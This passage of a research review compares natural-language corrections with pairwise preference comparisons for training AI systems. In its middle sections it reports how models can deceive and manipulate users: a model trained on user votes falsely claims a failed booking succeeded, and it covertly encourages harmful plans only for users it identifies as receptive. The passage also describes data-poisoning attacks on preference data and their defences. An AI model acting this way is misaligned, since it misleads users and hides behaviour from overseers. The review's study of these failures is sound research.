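where $\psi$ lists an answer's features and $\beta$ is a constant. The change doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each comparison could do, without knowing which ones are false.

The researchers' main defence removes the comparisons that could do the most damage, and a milder version gives them less weight. In a deliberately extreme test, they reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on honest data. When the attacker reversed the most influential comparisons, the distance was 0.155 without a defence, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with removal. Against an attacker pursuing a specific target, removal improved on ordinary regularisation by only 9%. Removal also discards honest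 comparisons, which could outweigh its benefit when attacks are smaller.

### One hostile comparison and one hostile sentence

The same formula limits the effect of a single comparison. The feature lists have a length of at most 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2. With 160,000 comparisons and $\beta = 1$, reversing one comparison changes the average training step by at most 1/80,000, and only along the line between two answers already in the data.

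SDPO, the method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that rescores every token of an answer in hindsight, sets no similar limit on the effect of a sentence. The penalty for a token grows without limit as its revised probability approaches zero, so a hostile sentence can strongly penalize hundreds of tokens at once. A developer could cap the penalty, but the cap would also weaken the effect of honest complaints.

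SDPO has some protection because it learns almost nothing from messages that the model treats as irrelevant. But a false complaint about the answer is still relevant. A model that abandons right answers when a user objects would presumably also give them lower scores when it rescores them, so training could turn sycophancy in conversation into a lasting change to the model.

Other training methods give a sentence even more influence. When a model rewrites its answer to follow a remark, the remark can introduce something that neither of two existing answers contained. C3PO turns one remark into many training examples, and an expert's critique can influence a reward model that scores thousands of answers. This influence makes honest corrections efficient, but it also lets dishonest ones have a large effect. None of these studies directly compared the effects of hostile corrections and hostile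 pairwise preferences. Hostile preferences are harder to spot, because a reversed preference looks like a difference in taste, while a moderator can read a written correction and see what the user is asking for.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions using scored feedback. Manipulated feedback did more harm than planted queries, raising the success rate of attacks by up to 48 percentage points. Against one attack that used fake scores, a simple defence called highlighting cut the increase from 23 points to 7 without making the system less useful.

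Feedback can also spread between users without any training, through a shared memory. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), an assistant's memory contained a note that its user liked a certain milk tea with extra ice and a record that someone else had ordered the same drink hot. The assistant used the other person's preference, even though the system had labelled whose preference was whose and the prompt included an instruction not to copy other people's. Nobody in this example was hostile. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, argues that when several people share a memory, the system must enforce limits on whose remarks apply to whom.

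People who mean no harm can also distort feedback by exaggerating their preferences so that the shared model suits them better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that if a method gives none of its $k$ labellers a reason to misreport, then in the worst case it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible result for the group. The worst case involves people who want nearly opposite things, so the loss may be much smaller where tastes are similar.

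### Systems that learn to avoid complaints

The system can also influence the users who correct it. When developers train a system to get good feedback, it can get that feedback by improving its work or by changing what users know, believe or feel when they give it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a safety-tuned, eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. After a few rounds of training, the assistant claimed the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it encouraged users' harmful plans or agreed with extreme political views.

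Even when only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy-like setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what they had revealed about themselves. It encouraged only those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues point out that such personalisation can look just like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to certain cues. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect it.

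The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but made little difference to its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

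The users were simulated, and the researchers call one of the four settings unrealistic. But they also cite a study from the same period, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, and Hillel and colleagues list OpenAI's account of this among the warnings about learning from user feedback.

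These experiments used votes. Written corrections may give the model less incentive to manipulate users, because a method that learns from the content of a complaint moves the model towards what the user asked for and doesn't directly reward it for being praised. But the method still depends on the user noticing a problem. The traveller who wrongly believes the ticket is booked won't write a correction, and a developer who counts that silence as approval will train the model to make the same false claim again.

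### The case for deferring anyway

A system that follows only the corrections it judges to be sound may have worse judgement than the user. Lee tested how much a model gains if it rejects a correction only when its first answer is probably right. With perfect knowledge of which first answers were right, Qwen3-4B would have gained 6.9 points of accuracy. With the best available estimate, it gained at most 0.4. So a model that rejects corrections only when its answer seems right will still often keep wrong answers.

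A system that overrides people for their own good can also be wrong about why it does so. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models reason privately before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for what it described as their benefit. Feedback had distorted the judgement the model would need to decide which feedback to trust. If such a system can also reject users' objections, nothing they say will correct it.

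Deferring to a mistaken user also often does little harm. A shopper who wrongly believes that a smaller lamp will fit the shelf can return it, and a robot that looks in the wrong cabinet can look in another. If a user wants a paragraph cut because "it repeats the introduction", the system should cut it even if it repeats nothing, because the document belongs to the user. The system can still mention that it found no repetition.

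This argument is strongest when the consequences fall on the person who gave the correction and can be undone. It doesn't require the system to treat what the user said as true, or to pass it on to anyone else. An assistant can write "the meeting is on Tuesday" in one person's email because they insisted, note that the calendar lists it for Wednesday, and leave the calendar unchanged.

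## How much a correction tells compared with a choice

A natural-language correction can give more information about what a user wants than a choice between two options, which gives at most one bit. Both usually give less than they could. People pick the wrong option, systems misread corrections, and sometimes nearly every user would have given the same answer, so it reveals little about any one of them.

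### Counting the bits

The mutual information that Hirota and colleagues used to choose robot motions takes account of all this. For an intent $w$ and an answer $F$, it is

$$I(w; F) = H(F) - H(F \mid w)$$

$H(F)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $H(F \mid w)$ is the part that comes from noise.

Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer either of two lamps and picks the one they prefer 80% of the time. The entropy of the user's answer, $H(F)$, is one bit. Noise accounts for $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2$, or 0.72 bits, so the choice provides only 0.28 bits of information about the user's preference.

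Suppose the user instead names one of ten features and a direction, as in "smaller" or "brighter". There are 20 possible remarks. If they are equally likely and the system always understands them, each remark provides $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. If the system misreads 20% of remarks, mistaking each of those for one of the other 19 at random, the errors remove $0.72 + 0.2\log_2 19$, or 1.57 bits. That leaves 2.75 bits, about as much as ten of the noisy choices provide.

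This advantage shrinks when most users would give the same correction. If a robot is moving very slowly, most people will say "faster" whatever else they care about. The table includes a case where 90% of users would give the same answer and the rest would be split evenly among the alternatives.

| Situation | Choice between two | Remark on one of ten features |
|---|---|---|
| All answers equally likely, no errors | 1.00 bits | 4.32 bits |
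| All answers equally likely, 20% errors | 0.28 bits | 2.75 bits |
| 90% give the same answer, no errors | 0.47 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 90% give the same answer, 20% errors | 0.10 bits | 0.47 bits |

A system can often avoid a comparison with a predictable answer by picking another pair. It is therefore fairest to compare a predictable remark with a balanced choice, where the user is equally likely to prefer either option. If users choose wrongly 20% of the time, the choice provides 0.28 bits of information and the remark only somewhat more, at 0.47.

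The calculation also assumes that each intent leads to one remark. If three faults bother a user equally and they mention one at random, the remark conveys $\log_2 3$, or 1.58, fewer bits, even when the system understands every word. This loss is as large as the loss from misreading a fifth of all remarks.

Some of the systems that researchers have tested have fewer than ten features. The ten-person robot study used only three, and the instructions had already settled which way two of them should go. That left four sensible remarks, so a remark could provide two bits at most.

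### What "smaller" leaves out

Equal amounts of information can also be about different things. The correction "smaller" identifies a feature and a direction, but not how much more the shopper would pay for a smaller lamp. A system needs this trade-off rate when no lamp is best in every respect.

Choices can directly measure the rate at which a user trades one feature for another. If a shopper picks a lamp that is one size smaller but three price steps more expensive, a size step is worth more to them than three price steps. Jeon and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, and the answer rules out everything on one side. The boundary's position depends on how the two items differ, so a system can choose items that test a particular rate. But a comparison can also reveal nothing about a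 feature. In one of their examples, two routes both reach the goal, so choosing between them doesn't show how much the goal matters.

A system that takes "smaller" literally learns nothing about how much the shopper values size relative to price. Jeon and colleagues' model treats feedback as a choice among possible remarks, so it can also use the fact that the shopper could have said "cheaper" but didn't. Suppose a step down in price is worth 1 point to every shopper, and a step down in size is worth 0.5, 2 or 4 points, with equal probability. The shopper can say only "smaller" or "cheaper", each of which changes the lamp by one step, and $\beta$ is one.

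| Value of a size step | Chance of saying "smaller" | Probability after hearing it | Chance of choosing the smaller, dearer lamp | Probability after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 38% | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| 2 points | 73% | 35% | 27% | 25% |
| 4 points | 95% | 46% | 73% | 68% |

One lamp here costs three price steps more than the other. From "smaller", the system can infer that size probably matters more than price, but it can barely distinguish a shopper who values a size step at 2 points from one who values it at 4, because both would usually say the same thing. The choice distinguishes them better. Averaged over both possible answers, the remark provides 0.21 bits about the rate and the choice provides 0.25, so pragmatic inference recovers most of what the literal reading missed.

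The difference grows as the system asks more questions. With a reward this simple, the remark always compares one step of size with one step of price, however often the system asks, but with comparisons the system can change the price gap each time and estimate the rate more precisely.

Comparisons get harder as they approach the shopper's actual rate, because the two lamps become nearly equal in value to the shopper. Hirota and colleagues note that people struggle to choose consistently between near-equal options. A shopper who knows their rate well enough could also state it outright, as in "I'd pay ten pounds more for one size smaller", which would save several questions.

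### Learning from what people don't mention

Jeon and colleagues show that their account of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard theory of pragmatic inference in conversation.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) tested a simpler version of this with unrestricted remarks. In its game, a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing what they are worth. A teacher who can see the values sends messages after each of ten rounds. Among 104 pairs of people, 63% of rounds included praise or criticism such as "Not a good move", 34% included a description such as "I think Yellow is bad", and only 6% included a statement of what the learner should have done. Teachers tended to describe the shapes early on and switch to praise as the learner improved.

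The researchers' program gives each message a score for how positive it is, $\zeta$, and works out which features the message is about, $f$. It then looks for feature values $w$ that explain the scores:

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

When the teacher says "Good job", $f$ counts the features of everything the robot has just collected. When the teacher says "Top left would have been better", $f$ counts the features of the objects in the top left corner. When the teacher gives a description, $f$ marks only the features the teacher named.

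The pragmatic version adds two rules. It treats a bare phrase such as "pink circles" as praise, and after each message it lowers the values of features the teacher didn't mention. In live play with new human teachers, the literal version averaged 34.7% of the best possible score and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners had reached 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The live test didn't test the two rules separately, so some of the gain may come from treating bare phrases as praise rather than from lowering the values of unmentioned features.

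When the pragmatic program learned from only one kind of remark in the same data, it averaged 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with statements of what the robot should have done.

In this game, not mentioning a feature suggests that it isn't worth pursuing, whereas a lamp shopper who doesn't mention price may be satisfied with it. A system that interprets silence by the wrong rule will change something it should have kept, or keep something it could have changed.

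Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, applied pragmatic inference to scope as well. Their speaker advises a mushroom picker, and can either give an instruction to take a particular mushroom or describe what a feature is worth, as in "blue is worth −2". How useful an utterance $u$ is depends on the horizon $H$, the number of choices that the listener will make with it:

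$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the listener's expected reward in the patch they can see, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over patches they may visit later. With a horizon of one, only the visible patch counts, and instructions are best. With longer horizons, descriptions do better because they also apply to mushrooms in later patches.

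A listener can reverse this reasoning. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking of the present patch, while a description suggests something more general. The researchers tested this on 2,772 utterances from 99 people. These people mostly gave instructions when the tourist they were advising had only one patch to visit, and descriptions otherwise. The researchers measured the average reward a listener would earn in future patches, out of a maximum of 1.75. A literal listener earned 0.79. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the horizon from the utterance earned 0.94. That was slightly more than the 0.93 earned by a listener that knew the true horizon, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

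In simulations, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) found that a pragmatic listener did worse than a literal one when it assumed a longer horizon than the speaker intended. In the experiment with people, the pragmatic listener's benefit came mainly from instructions. The model assumed that speakers would exaggerate when this would help the listener, but people often preferred a true description to a more useful exaggeration.

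### What the proofs assume

Several mathematical results guarantee that a system can learn from corrections, and their assumptions show where the guarantee could fail.

In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), the system shows an item and the user returns a slightly better one. The system then moves its weights towards the features of the better item:

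$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Phi(\text{improved}) - \Phi(\text{shown})$$

This is the same kind of update as the one for physical pushes on a robot arm. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the gap between the shown item and the best one that each improvement closes. If every improvement closes at least that share, the average loss per round after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

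Making four times as many corrections halves the upper bound on the system's loss. If each correction closes only a quarter of the gap between the system's suggestion and the best item, the system still learns, but it needs 16 times as many corrections to reach the same bound as it would if the user always gave the best item. If some corrections close less of the gap than assumed, the bound rises by an amount that depends on the shortfall.

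The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the user supplies an actual item. A correction like "smaller" gives only a direction, so the system must still find a smaller lamp that the user prefers. Jeon and colleagues point out that an improved item is essentially a comparison, since it shows that the user prefers the new item to the old one. It is more useful than an ordinary comparison because the user, who knows what they want, picked the new item.

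*Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies feedback that names a feature. The system labels an example and points to an earlier example as its reason. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature on which the two examples differ. When the correct labels follow from a decision tree or a similar set of rules, the number of mistakes depends on the size of those rules and not on how many features exist. This is useful for natural-language corrections, since someone who says "too shiny" spares the system from considering hundreds of other properties. But the basic result assumes that the teacher always names a feature that separates the two examples.

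Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, allow any kind of feedback in words. The system never sees the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, such as descriptions of a user's tastes, and discards those that the feedback contradicts. They measure how hard the learning problem is by the length of the longest series of actions in which each one still leaves real doubt about the reward of the next, and call this length the transfer eluder dimension.

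The main example is a solution with $L$ steps, each chosen from $|S|$ possibilities, that is correct only if every step is right. A combination lock with five dials of ten digits has the same structure.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | For the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $\lvert S\rvert \times L$ | 50 |
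| What the first wrong step should be | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct answer | A constant | 1 |

So words can be exponentially more informative than a reward. This result is about rewards, not comparisons, and the gap depends on the reward being the same for a nearly correct answer as for a completely wrong one. If the user preferred combinations with more correct digits and could declare a tie, the system could test two digits of one dial at a time. It would need at most five comparisons per dial, or 25 in all.

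Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from feedback in words is no harder than learning from rewards, provided that the feedback can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Feedback such as "Great job!" in response to a broken program does not meet this condition. Their algorithm, HELiX, takes an action if it is best under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise takes the best action under the most optimistic hypothesis. Its total loss over $T$ rounds grows at most with $T^{3/4}$, so the bound on average loss halves with 16 times as many rounds.

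These guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is on the system's list. It won't be if the user cares about the angle of a cup and the robot has no feature for that angle. The system must also be able to judge whether a remark fits a hypothesis. Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. Random slips are allowed, but a user who always confuses the robot's left with their own breaks this condition, and more remarks won't help.

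In practice, HELiX uses a language model for all these judgements. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored higher than ordinary step-by-step prompting on Battleship and Minesweeper. Both methods received the same feedback in words, so the comparison shows the value of the algorithm rather than of that feedback.

### Experiments that vary the feedback

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, come closest to a direct test of what naming features adds to a choice. In one of their tasks, people choose between mushrooms that differ in six features, including colour, smell and weight. Some also say which mushroom is better on individual features, and some describe which features mattered. The training loss combines the two kinds of preference:

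$$L = (1 - \beta)\,L_{\text{items}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Each part uses the Bradley–Terry model, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 (here just a mixing weight) worked best. The system also assumes that features the person doesn't mention don't affect the choice. For example, if someone prefers mushroom A because of its colour, the system swaps the two mushrooms' weights, assumes that the person would still prefer A, and adds this as a new comparison. When one feature out of six matters, swapping the other five in every combination turns one choice into as many as 32 comparisons. When three matter, swapping the other three gives at most eight, and when all six matter there is nothing to swap.

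With simulated users, the full method needed fewer pairs to learn an accurate reward than a method using choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The same pattern appeared with 36 people who each answered 30 questions, and with flight bookings, where GPT-4 had to extract the relevant features from real descriptions such as "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad".

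In the mushroom study, the researchers gave people a table of what each feature was worth and trained them to calculate scores from it. These people knew exactly which features mattered because they were applying the table, not their own tastes. Someone choosing a lamp for their home may give a reason that comes to mind easily but had little to do with the choice.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and road traffic. Each reward model learned from about 10,000 pieces of one kind, and a policy then trained on its scores. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot.

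A description here is a number that no user could supply, the average true reward of a cluster of similar situations. A correction is a better motion performed by an expert policy, and the reward model learns from its comparison with the original motion. Although neither is an ordinary remark, the results suggest that feedback about a whole class of situations teaches more than feedback about one motion, which fits what Sumers and colleagues found about descriptions.

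In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues ask when a robot has had enough feedback. In their paper, a correction is also an improved motion, and it must start from the same place as the original. They prove that answering every possible comparison would leave fewer possible reward functions than making every possible correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because every correction is a comparison, but many comparisons are between motions that start in different places and so aren't corrections.

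In a simulated grid with up to 40 answers, comparisons reduced the robot's uncertainty about the reward faster than corrections did. But corrections led sooner to a policy close to the best one, while with comparisons the robot's performance levelled off short of it. Larian and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, since corrections are especially helpful for reaching a goal.

Feedback that provides more bits of information can be less useful to a robot. The robot can choose a good motion without knowing the value of every motion, and corrections mostly give it information about motions better than the one it just made. Comparisons between two random bad motions also narrow down the reward function, but often in ways that don't affect what the robot should do.

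### Per answer, per minute and per training example

"More efficient" can mean needing fewer answers, less time to give them or less training data, and whether corrections or choices rank higher can depend on which of these is measured.

Peng and colleagues measured learning per pair of mushrooms, but a person who compares all six features as well as the mushrooms gives seven answers per pair, while a person who only chooses a mushroom gives one. Comparing the methods by time is fairer. People who compared every feature took significantly longer than those who only chose (p = 0.03). People who described the features that mattered did not take significantly longer (p = 0.41), although with 12 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

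The next table combines annotators' times from the summary-writing experiment by Scheurer and colleagues with the hypothetical error rates and features used above.

| Answer | Bits per answer | Seconds | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced choice, 20% errors | 0.28 | 62 | 0.27 |
| Varied remarks, 20% misread | 2.75 | 183 | 0.90 |
| Predictable remarks, 20% misread | 0.47 | 183 | 0.15 |

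A correction that takes three times as long to give as a choice must carry three times as much information to be as informative per minute. Predictable corrections carry more information than choices per answer, but less per minute. In the robot study, however, participants gave corrections slightly faster than they made choices.

Counting training examples can make language seem more informative than it is, because software can generate many examples from one. The 32 comparisons that Peng and colleagues derive from one choice don't contain 32 times the information, because they all depend on the assumption that unmentioned features didn't matter. If weight did matter to the person, the half of the comparisons with swapped weights may be labeled wrong.

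Counting corrections can also leave out earlier work. In the ten-person study, the system needed thousands of labelled pairs of motions before it could interpret the 20 remarks. A system that learns from choices needs no such preparation to interpret a choice such as "the left one".

However, a learner can learn more from the same amount of feedback when it includes words, as the story graders did when they learned from critiques instead of scores alone. A bit count does not capture this, because it measures how much information an answer gives about the user, not how well a particular learner will apply it to new stories.

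### Why comparisons remain useful

Comparisons are easy to answer and require no vocabulary. In the robot study, more people found them convenient than found remarks convenient.

Pairwise choices are also easy to check. A developer can show the same pair to several people and count how many agree. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Corrections can't be tallied this simply, because three people who look at the same lamp and say "smaller", "cheaper" and "less shiny" may all be right.

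Comparisons from different users are simple to pool because every answer has the same form. To pool written corrections, a system must first determine whether two people mean the same thing by a word such as "formal". But users' tastes can differ even when their answers share a format, and a majority vote can hide a real difference between two groups of users.

A system can use more than one kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues learn a single reward function by multiplying the probabilities of all the answers so far, whatever their kind. They also propose that the system ask for the kind it expects to be most informative, allowing for how much of the user's time each takes. In their simulations, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

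The lamp calculations suggest a similar order, with corrections first and pairwise choices second. A correction is most valuable while the system doesn't know which of many features the user cares about. Once it knows that size and price both matter, a few well-chosen pairs can show how much of one the user would give up for the other.

When users can choose what kind of feedback to give, their choice is also evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, which suggests that stopping was better than anything a correction would have achieved. Similarly, a shopper who types a remark instead of choosing between two lamps may mean that neither is close to what they want.
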